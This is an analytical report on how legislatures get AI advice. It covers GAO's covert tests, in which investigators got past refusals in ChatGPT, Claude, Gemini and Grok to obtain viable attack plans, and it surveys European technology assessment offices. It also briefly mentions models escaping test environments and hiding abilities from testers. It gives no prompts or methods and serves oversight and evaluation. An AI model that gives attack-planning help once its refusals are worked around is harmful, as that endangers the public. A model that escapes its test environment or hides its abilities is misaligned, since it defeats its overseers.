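Some of the options conflict with each other or with the findings. One would restrict autonomous and unpredictable AI in consequential functions until someone certifies it. Without accepted criteria for evaluating these tools, nobody could certify them convincingly, so the restriction might last for years. Requiring a person's approval for important actions is safer when the tool is wrong, but it slows the response to an attack run by software. An agency might reasonably let a tool disconnect one laptop by itself but require approval before it shut down a hospital's network.

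GAO also suggests keeping a fallback, such as rule-based software or a manual procedure, in case an AI system fails. This is among the most useful ideas on the list because a fallback would help whether the failure came from an attack, a bad update or a model that misbehaved on its own.

GAO calls its list of options "a menu of alternatives" and addresses it to legislatures, agencies, standards organizations and industry, so each can easily leave the work to the others. Congress could avoid this by picking two or three options and asking GAO what they would cost.

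It is unclear how long the assessment took. EPTA, an international network of parliamentary technology offices that includes GAO, gives a start date of May 2026 in its project database entry, *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*. That would mean GAO finished in six months. But the study's job number is lower than that of a brief GAO published in December 2025, so if GAO numbers its jobs in order, the work began before May 2026.

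### What GAO had already written about generative AI

GAO's 2024 assessment of how companies develop generative AI relied heavily on what the developers said. They told GAO that they monitor how people use their models after release and hire a range of experts for red teaming. One developer said it restricts users who break its rules. The companies also conceded that malicious users constantly look for new ways to attack the models, according to Biometric Update.

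Interviews are a good way to find out which safeguards a developer has, but they don't reliably show whether those safeguards work. A developer can truthfully say it employs excellent red teams even if its product still gives dangerous answers to a persistent user.

A 2025 GAO assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment covered unsafe systems, privacy, cybersecurity, bias and accountability. GAO found it hard to make definitive statements about these risks, partly because private developers don't disclose key technical information, an obstacle FFRDCs also face.

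GAO also writes two-page briefs on new technologies. One in 2025 covered AI agents, and another, *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), covered the malicious use of generative AI. In the second, published that December, GAO wrote that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards, and warned that safeguards need continuous development.

These publications treat advanced AI mainly as something people might misuse or that might not work properly. They give Congress much less help with the possibility that an AI system might pursue a goal nobody gave it. The cybersecurity assessment comes closest to addressing this in its discussion of AI agents, and several of its options would limit what an agent can do without permission. But a person directed the AI in both incidents in its summary.

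### The covert tests

GAO has used undercover investigators for many years, usually to test government programs. In 2014, for example, it invented applicants for subsidized health insurance and got coverage for most of them. Testing private companies' chatbots was unusual, but GAO didn't need the companies' cooperation, because anyone can open an account and type a question.

Senator Maggie Hassan requested the study as ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, so the objection NOAA's lawyer raised to the DOGE audit would have ruled out this study too. GAO dated the report October 16, 2026 and released it on November 18.

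GAO used usage statistics to choose the four most popular platforms as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It chose two scenarios with advice from experts, one meant to cause mass casualties and the other economic harm, and randomly assigned two platforms to each. GAO found that all four platforms produced feasible information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Every platform at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but GAO got past these safeguards with commonly known techniques.

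The investigators checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts. They worked with experts to decide which parts they could validate safely, so "viable" partly means that knowledgeable people thought a plan would work. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that the investigators also found errors during the site visits, such as misplaced roads. An attacker could have noticed mistakes like these on a visit, so they weaken the finding only slightly.

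GAO published the results without saying which platform produced which plan, and withheld its prompts and the sensitive details. This was sensible, but it means outsiders can't repeat the tests or judge how much skill they took.

### How much did the chatbots help?

The tests are good evidence that, in the spring of 2026, the safeguards on these products could fail. GAO had four successes, and one is enough to disprove a claim that a safeguard always works.

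The tests are weaker evidence of how often the safeguards fail. Investigators tested each platform only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Even if the four tests were independent and equally difficult, four successes would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 47%, at 95% confidence. That would still be an alarming rate for this kind of product. But the tests can't show that one company's safeguards are better than another's, particularly since the scenarios differed between platforms.

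A company's own figures can make its model look safer than it is. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one of the companies classified more than 300 of GAO's prompts. About a third got harmless answers, a third were refused, and in another third the model steered the conversation toward something safer. GAO still got the information it wanted, even though these figures suggest that the safeguards worked nearly every time. If only 1% of the answers had been harmful, that would have been three answers, which might be all an attacker needed. Answers that look harmless individually can also be dangerous together. Refusal rates are therefore a poor measure of safety against someone who keeps trying.

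It's much harder to tell how much the chatbots added to what a person could have done anyway. GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but said the platforms assembled it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The "hours" come from the tests, but GAO couldn't measure the "weeks or months" because it had no comparison group of similar people doing the same tasks without AI. RAND's experiment on biological attacks did have one, and found no significant benefit from the chatbots of 2023.

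The two results are compatible. RAND tested older models on a harder kind of attack and measured the quality of the plans after seven weeks of work. A chatbot could save a lot of time without improving the final plan. This would still be dangerous if it helped people who would otherwise have lost interest, but GAO's tests can't show how many such people there are.

The 12-hour figure should be interpreted cautiously for the same reason. GAO cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its investigators do this kind of work professionally, and a beginner might take longer or miss a serious mistake in an answer. Someone with a plan may also lack the materials, practical skill or willingness to carry it out.

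ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, and that users in Yemen tried unsuccessfully to build missiles with help from Anthropic's model. These cases are some evidence that people use chatbots to seek help with attacks and weapons, but they don't show whether the shootings would have happened without AI.

Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, told an interviewer that the results were evidence that the products are "not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them." That is fair if he means that a company can't guarantee what its chatbot will tell a determined user. This differs from the loss of control that RAND studied, because the models in GAO's tests were, if anything, too willing to do what a person asked.

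### Replies from the companies and Congress

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. Google noted that GAO had used earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledged that work remained. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to make each release safer. These claims are plausible, but newer models may also contain more knowledge that could be misused, so the risk may not have fallen even if the safeguards have improved. Repeating the tests would be the obvious way to find out.

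Anthropic gave the most detailed objections. It accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it couldn't verify GAO's findings and disputed the comparison between models. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, though evidently not in enough detail to satisfy Anthropic. A company that can't see which answers were dangerous will struggle to fix the specific weakness, so GAO ought to have a secure way to show it the full record.

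Anthropic also said it designs its safeguards assuming that any one of them can be beaten, and uses several layers. One layer might be investigators who review suspicious accounts and call the police. GAO tested whether a chatbot would give out the information, not whether a company would have caught a real attacker afterward. But a company would have to act very fast to catch someone who needed the chatbot for less than a day.

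The report ends with observations and makes no recommendations. There was no agency for GAO to correct and no federal standard for how often a chatbot may fail. GAO could still have suggested legislation to Congress, as it did that month in its audit of the Pentagon. The cybersecurity assessment, released two days after the covert tests, offers 16 options, but they are mostly about securing networks and the AI tools that defend them.

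Hassan will lead the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee when Democrats take control in January, and has promised that one of its first hearings will be about AI risks and how to make AI safer. Her statement that a terrorist could "walk away with a concrete playbook" in under 12 hours omits GAO's caution about the user's experience. In the House, Pfluger has separately requested evidence of how extremists have used AI in practice, which the tests do not provide.

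Congress could also ask GAO to repeat the tests on current models, with several people trying each platform and others attempting the same tasks using only the internet. Some participants should be beginners. The results would be more useful to Hassan's committee than another demonstration that safeguards can fail, a point GAO had already made to Congress in December 2025.

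## Parliamentary research and technology assessment offices outside the United States

Many other parliaments have a research service like CRS, a technology assessment office like GAO's, or both. They differ most in who writes the reports. In Britain, parliament's own staff write them; in France, legislators do; and in Germany, an institute in Karlsruhe does so under contract. The Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland use separate public bodies.

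| Body | Who writes | Who picks the topics | What readers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| POST (UK) | Parliament's staff and visiting PhD students | Staff, advised by a board of members and scientists | Evidence, without conclusions |
| House of Commons Library (UK) | Parliament's staff | Staff and members | Evidence, without recommendations |
| STOA (European Parliament) | Mostly outside researchers | A panel of members | Policy options |
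| OPECST (France) | Deputies and senators | Mostly the two chambers | Recommendations |
| TAB (Germany) | An outside institute under contract | The research committee, by consensus | Policy options |
| Rathenau Instituut (Netherlands) | The institute's own staff | The institute's board | Often recommendations |

### Staff, legislators and outsiders

Britain has two such offices, which are part of the same team. The House of Commons Library is the closer match to CRS, since it prepares briefings for debates and answers thousands of confidential questions from members each year. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which serves both houses, does slower work that draws on academic research. Its head, Bennett (2026), writes in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* that POST has 13 permanent staff, eight of whom work on research.

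The European Parliament splits the work similarly. Staff of the European Parliamentary Research Service write briefings for members, while STOA, a panel of members, commissions longer studies of science and technology, mostly from outside researchers.

A July 1983 law created France's Parliamentary Office for the Evaluation of Scientific and Technological Choices, or OPECST. It consists of 18 deputies and 18 senators, who sign its reports. Staff and a council of scientists help them.

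Germany's Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag (TAB) tries to keep scientists and politicians apart. Its head, Grunwald, contrasts this design with two others in *Science Advice to Parliaments* (2026). In France's OPECST, politicians are in charge and use science for their own purposes. The Rathenau Instituut has only a loose connection to politics, because it belongs to the Dutch Royal Academy of Sciences.

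The Norwegian Board of Technology and TA-SWISS are also separate public bodies. TA-SWISS is now part of the Swiss Academies of Arts and Sciences, although EPTA's *Organisational rules* still list it under a government science council.

Legislators who sign a report have a reason to push for it, but they also have to please their party and voters. An institute outside parliament can be blunter, but it has to compete with everyone else for members' attention.

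### How the German contract works

In 1989 the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, considered three designs for a technology assessment office. According to TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag*, the Social Democrats wanted a unit of about 15 people inside parliament, and the Greens wanted a foundation run jointly by members and outside experts. The governing Christian Democrats and Free Democrats wanted to hire an outside institute, and they had the votes. The Christian Democrats had first proposed a technology office in 1973, when they were in opposition and had no ministries to advise them.

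The Bundestag (2025) says in its handbook that it put TAB outside its administration to draw on existing expertise, keep the arrangement flexible, and reduce the risk of party interference.

About every 18 months, TAB's staff collect requests from all the committees and party groups. They usually get 40 to 50 and can carry out about 12. TAB proposes a selection, a group with one member from each party discusses it, and the research committee decides. TAB reports that in the latest round, on June 24, 2026, the committee approved three full projects and nine shorter studies from about 50 proposals. Another six will become short briefs.

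The committee has to choose topics by consensus. In Germany the governing parties automatically have a majority on every committee, so an ordinary vote would let them block any study that might embarrass the government. The consensus rule gives the opposition a share of the studies, which is more than an American minority party would have if NOAA's lawyer had been right about GAO. But it must also make it easier for a single party to block a topic.

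TAB then works without political direction. It usually commissions reports from outside specialists, combines them, and sets out options with their likely consequences. The committee formally accepts the finished report, which means only that TAB did what it was hired to do. Members argue about the content afterward. TAB publishes the report once it is accepted, and it can then enter debates as an official Bundestag paper, according to TAB's *Technikfolgen abschätzen für Parlament und Gesellschaft* (2025).

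The Bundestag puts the contract to run its Office of Technology Assessment (TAB) out to tender every five years. The same Karlsruhe institute has run TAB since 1990, through a three-year pilot and seven five-year terms, the latest of which ends in August 2028. The institute is now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), a large research university. In 2018 the committee heard presentations from the applicants and then voted unanimously for Karlsruhe. The 2023 decision was also unanimous.

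Germany puts its contract out to tender far more often than the Pentagon does, with much the same result. An institute that has done the job for decades is hard to beat, as the Navy found when it looked for alternatives to the Center for Naval Analyses. The tenders may still have some effect, since Karlsruhe's partners have changed over the years and the current ones bring skills in spotting new technologies early and running public dialogues. Grunwald, who heads both TAB and the Karlsruhe institute, credits the five-year limit with keeping TAB adaptable, but is not a neutral judge.

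### Is TAB independent?

A contract with a university creates a conflict of interest that FFRDCs run by universities also face. KIT has research programs that need public money, and TAB advises the committee that deals with research policy. The contract therefore makes TAB's head responsible for TAB's neutrality and bars KIT's leadership from giving instructions on TAB's advice.

TAB's study of fusion power is a good test of whether this works. KIT, which employs the study's writers, does a lot of fusion research and would have gained from an enthusiastic report. Yet the study found that basic questions about materials, cost and the fit with renewable energy were still open, and TAB (2026) says in summary that no significant contribution from fusion to Germany's energy transition or climate goals is in sight. This is only one study, but its finding went against the employer's interests, and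 GAO's reviews of the American centers mostly lack evidence of that kind.

In March 2022 someone used Germany's freedom of information law to request TAB's original contract and its successors. The Bundestag administration replied, in *Antrag nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)*, that it had to assume the contracts contained trade secrets. Anyone can read the American regulation on FFRDCs, but without TAB's contract, outsiders have to rely mainly on descriptions by the two parties to it.

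TAB is probably safer than IDA was in 2025. Hegseth could order the Pentagon's testing office to end its contractor support, but no German minister can cut off TAB that way, because its client is a parliamentary committee that includes opposition members. The committee could still choose another operator in 2028, or parliament could drop the service. Grunwald calls parliamentary technology assessment fragile in principle and notes that populist parties have hurt it in some European countries, though not in Germany.

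After each election, 60% to 80% of the committee's members are new, and most of the newcomers have never heard of TAB. Its reports have to be balanced, which makes them less attractive to journalists, who prefer a strong claim.

### What TAB has written about AI

TAB finished 14 studies in 2024 and 2025, and only the one on deepfakes was mainly about AI. That study examined how fake video, images and audio affect public information, legal certainty and trust, and what could curb their misuse without slowing innovation. TAB chose one of its shorter formats for the study, which is faster but somewhat less detailed.

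TAB published its study of deepfakes on March 2, 2026, according to TAB's *Digital society and economy*. The study found that the technology had improved rapidly since the first deepfakes in 2017. Deepfakes do harm in many areas but also have good uses, for example in teaching and entertainment. The study examines gaps in the law and discusses what government, technology and civil society could do about them. It came out about nine years after the first deepfakes, too late to help members of parliament with the early cases.

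AI is a much larger part of the program for 2026 and 2027. TAB will study AI in healthcare, in culture and the media, and in the humanities and social sciences. It will also study "Law as Code", which means writing laws in a form that computers can apply, and the potential and risks of AI agents. The project on agents could cover this year's cases of models breaking out of their test environments, but the program runs to the end of 2027, and agents will have changed by then.

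TAB can study severe risks when parliament asks. Its best-known report examined a long power failure across much of Germany and concluded that many people would die within days. TAB also has a "Resilience Radar" to look for threats to critical infrastructure. Its design would also allow a similarly sober study of losing control of an AI system, but a committee or party group would have to propose it, and the others would have to agree to give it one of about 12 places.

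Austria's parliament received a brief on AI agents more than a year before TAB's committee approved a study of the same subject. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) wrote the six-page brief, *KI-Agenten* (May 2025), with help from the Karlsruhe institute. It describes agents as able to solve complex tasks and pursue goals without close human supervision. A later ITA brief, *KI und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), covers the risk that workers lose skills to AI and that young people find it harder to get a first job.

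### How POST writes a briefing

PhD students often draft the briefings published by Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). POST takes about 30 of them a year for three months each, and outside research bodies fund them. Together they do seven and a half person-years of work annually, nearly as much as POST's eight permanent research staff.

A typical briefing, called a POSTnote, takes 13 weeks to write. Before that, POST announces the project and invites anyone with relevant expertise to send in evidence. The student then works under a permanent member of staff:

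- **Weeks 1 to 5:** The student settles the scope, reads the main literature and interviews up to 15 people from universities, companies, government and public interest groups.
- **By week 8:** The student and supervisor finish a draft of no more than 3,600 words, apart from the summary and tables.
- **Weeks 8 to 12:** Two colleagues in parliament check it, followed by outside reviewers, who have 10 working days.
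- **Week 13:** POST's head and a professional editor go over the final version.

POST's outside reviewers include its board, contributors with different views and the government department concerned. POST asks them to comment only on accuracy, impartiality and focus. A department could use its comments on impartiality to soften a criticism, much as an American agency can when GAO sends it a draft. The other reviewers and POST's staff are the main protection against that.

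POST is even more reserved than CRS. It gives no conclusions of its own, and a POSTnote may end with a table of points for members to consider, where CRS would list what Congress could do. POST's AI work follows this pattern. *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* (2025) covers how British workplaces use AI and how it affects job opportunities and working conditions. *Artificial intelligence for cyber resilience* (2026) covers how AI could help protect critical services and the problems that new cyber threats create.

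POST's general note, *Policy implications of artificial intelligence (AI)*, covers the benefits and risks of AI and the options for regulating it. The risks in its summary are privacy, intellectual property and disinformation. These are real problems for British legislators, but the summary doesn't mention concerns about losing control of AI.

Members can also get help in person. POST and Britain's public research funder place eight senior researchers, who keep their university jobs, in parliament three days a week. One of them specializes in AI. A specialist like this can explain a new incident to a committee within days, instead of after a 13-week process.

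### France's legislators write their own report

In July 2023 the leaders of both French chambers asked OPECST to study generative AI. OPECST's president called the joint request a rare procedure (OPECST, 2024). Three politicians from across French politics wrote the report: Alexandre Sabatou of the far-right National Rally, Patrick Chaize of the center-right Republicans and Corinne Narassiguin of the Socialists.

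In *ChatGPT, et après ?*, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) set out to assess the state of the technology and anticipate where it was going. They compared France's AI strategy with 17 others, six in the European Union and 11 elsewhere, and examined about 10 projects for governing AI worldwide.

They harshly criticized the government, writing that the national strategy still had no one in charge and shifted with official announcements. Its coordinator had no real authority, and the post was often vacant. To show how far behind France was, they noted that its Jean Zay supercomputer would soon have 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips, while Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 in a single machine.

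Sabatou and colleagues warn that Europe could become a "digital colony" and argue that a good AI at home is better than a very good one abroad. They also want France to drop the "Start-up Nation" policy, which they call too elitist. These are political judgments that parliamentary staff in London or Washington would not have written, and readers who disagree can discount them. Still, a Socialist and a member of the National Rally agreed on them, which is at least some indication of what the French parliament might accept.

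The report makes 18 recommendations, including AI training for schoolchildren and workers, a French or European supply chain for AI, and a single global regime under the United Nations. It also recommends that the government revive Confiance.ai, a program on trustworthy industrial AI that had cost only €3.75 million a year. Two of the recommendations would give legislators more to do, by putting a deputy and a senator on the steering committee of the February 2025 AI summit in Paris and by making OPECST the permanent monitor of the government's AI policy. Permanent monitoring by OPECST may be a good idea, but the office has an interest in recommending it.

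The official summary has less than a page on existential risk. Sabatou and colleagues call AI that surpasses human abilities an uncertain hypothesis with a fragile scientific basis. They contrast Musk's fears with AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that current systems lack common sense and any real autonomy. This described the public argument fairly but gave legislators little help in deciding who was right, and the point about autonomy has since become much less accurate.

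OPECST's first recommendation was that the Paris summit give up an approach "exclusively" focused on risk. This was reasonable, since AI also affects schools, jobs and culture. But the earlier summits in Britain and South Korea had concentrated on safety because few other international meetings did. The French government had already chosen five themes for Paris, only one of which was trustworthy AI, so it was moving toward a broader agenda without OPECST's advice.

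The office returned to the subject with a public hearing in April 2026. According to OPECST's transcript, one senator conceded that some developments were arriving faster than the office had imagined. The program, OPECST's *Où va l'IA ?* (2026), lists nine speakers on two panels, most of them from universities, research institutes and industry, and one from an AI safety organization, the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA. Sabatou and Narassiguin, who organized the hearing, put that speaker on the panel about how people use AI, although a discussion of losing control would have fitted better on the panel about technical progress.

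### Why the reports take so long

The French report took 16 months from request to publication, and a POST briefing takes three to six months. That is acceptable for a subject like forests but awkward for AI. Reasoning models suddenly became more capable just as Sabatou and colleagues were finishing, who had to hold the new hearing partly to catch up.

The offices are trying to work faster. TAB, which used to produce reports of several hundred pages, now also offers short studies. POST is working with the Commons Library on quick summaries written with outside experts. POST has also tried AI tools for summarizing interviews, and used one to sort submissions from hundreds of experts for its 2024 survey of future issues. In November 2025, TAB set rules for its staff's use of generative AI at every stage of a study (TAB 2025).

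AI can save time on transcripts and literature, but it won't shorten the wait for a committee to agree on topics or for outside reviewers to reply. Those steps do much to make the reports trustworthy, so an office that cut them to keep pace with AI could lose its advantage over a think tank or a chatbot.

### EPTA and the reuse of expertise

The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), founded in 1990, connects these offices so they can exchange ideas and projects. It now has associate members as far away as Chile and Japan. EPTA's home page gives its membership as 23, but its 2024 report gives 25.

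EPTA's members write a joint report most years. EPTA (2023) announced one on generative AI that combined the perspectives of different parliaments. EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024) examined how AI might affect elections and public debate, how parliaments and public services could use it well, and how democracies could keep control of it. It described generative AI as more powerful and unpredictable than older kinds of AI. Its concern with democratic control is close to concern about severe risk, but it starts from AI's effects on institutions rather than from what an AI system might do by itself.

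Members then turned to energy in the 2025 joint report and urban transport at the November 2026 conference in Athens, but individual offices have kept working on AI. In Catalonia, for example, the parliament's science advisers, CAPCIT, published *AI* (2025), a brief on what AI means for parliaments and public authorities.

These offices' reports are less independent of one another than they may seem. The Karlsruhe institute runs TAB, helps to write the Austrian briefs, and leads a group of institutes that advises the European Parliament, according to On Think Tanks' *Institut für Technikfolgenabschätzung und Systemanalyse*. If papers for the German, Austrian and European parliaments agree about AI agents, the same specialists may have worked on all three. Sharing scarce expertise is sensible for small offices, and having several customers makes the institute harder to pressure. But a mistake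 could reach all three parliaments, and the papers' agreement would make it look well tested.

### Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea

Most of the well-known parliamentary research services outside Europe follow the staff model. In Canada, analysts at the Library of Parliament explain bills and help committees draft their reports. They wrote a summary of Bill C-27, which would have created the country's first general AI law. The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, so no one can say whether better analysis would have improved the final law.

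Australia's Parliamentary Library also answers members' questions and writes digests of bills. A digest is useful for checking what a bill on deepfakes would make illegal, for instance. But staff can't write one until the government or a member has proposed a law, so digests are a poor way to raise a risk that no one in parliament has thought about yet.

Japan and South Korea both have associate members in EPTA. The research bureau of Japan's National Diet Library owes much to American advisers, who helped design the library after the Second World War with the Library of Congress in mind. South Korea's National Assembly Research Service opened in 2007 and resembles CRS. Members of the assembly had a more immediate use for advice on AI than most legislators, because they passed a broad AI law in December 2024 that took effect in January 2026. The two services write mainly in Japanese and Korean,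 which limits how much other countries learn from them.

### Asking the public

Some European offices consult ordinary citizens, which GAO and CRS seldom do. EPTA lists citizen panels among its members' methods, alongside workshops and expert interviews. In the late 1980s, Denmark's Board of Technology popularized a type of citizen panel called the consensus conference. About 15 laypeople read about a technology, question experts in public over several days, and write a joint statement for parliament.

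This could work well for parts of AI policy. A panel of citizens could discuss whether patients should be able to refuse a diagnosis by AI, or how many wrongly rejected benefit claims would be too many. A GAO panel of engineers and company lawyers could easily overlook such questions, and experts have no special authority on them. But citizens can't judge whether a model is hiding its abilities from testers. With 15 people, the result also depends a good deal on who turns up.

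Even the European offices often rely on experts. POST interviews specialists and interested organizations. OPECST streamed its April hearing and let viewers send in questions. This format costs little and is open to everyone, but it tends to attract people who already care about the subject.

The Danish Board of Technology involved the public in its work, but it still lost its government funding in 2011 and became a private foundation. The United States had closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

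### Do legislators use the work?

The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has the best figures on how its research is used. According to Bennett, its research was cited in 54 debates, committee reports and Library briefings from January to July 2025. Three members used it in a July debate on generative AI in schools. A House of Lords committee used it in a report on AI companies, and the government used it in a study of how AI might develop by 2030.

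The total is less impressive than it looks because some of those citations come from the Commons Library, which belongs to the same team. It leaves out private meetings and members who used a briefing without saying so. A citation shows that someone found a useful fact, but a member may cite a briefing to support a view formed long before.

Committees probably benefit the most from POST. They use its briefings to decide what to investigate, define terms and find witnesses, and the government has to respond to committee reports. POST's briefings on AI contain no recommendations, but they can inform ministers through these reports.

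In Germany, committees took the lead on 13 TAB reports between 2017 and March 2022, and committees other than the research committee ordered eight of them. This suggests interest beyond the research committee, which is TAB's own client. Grunwald gives a few examples of direct influence. In 2003, a study of nanotechnology led the Bundestag to call for research on the technology's health risks, and a study of power failures led to a review of civil protection.

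Grunwald also credits a TAB study with contributing to the European Parliament's 2019 decision to abolish summer time, but abolition depended on the member states agreeing on a common schedule. None of these examples concerns AI. The closest is a debate on data mining in which members used a TAB report as a source.

France has the clearest link between an assessment office and national AI policy, although the influence came more from one person than from the office. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and deputy who chaired OPECST, wrote a report on AI for the prime minister, and President Macron based the 2018 national strategy on it. But France continued to fall behind other countries after 2018, according to an April 2023 report by its national audit office that Sabatou and colleagues cite.
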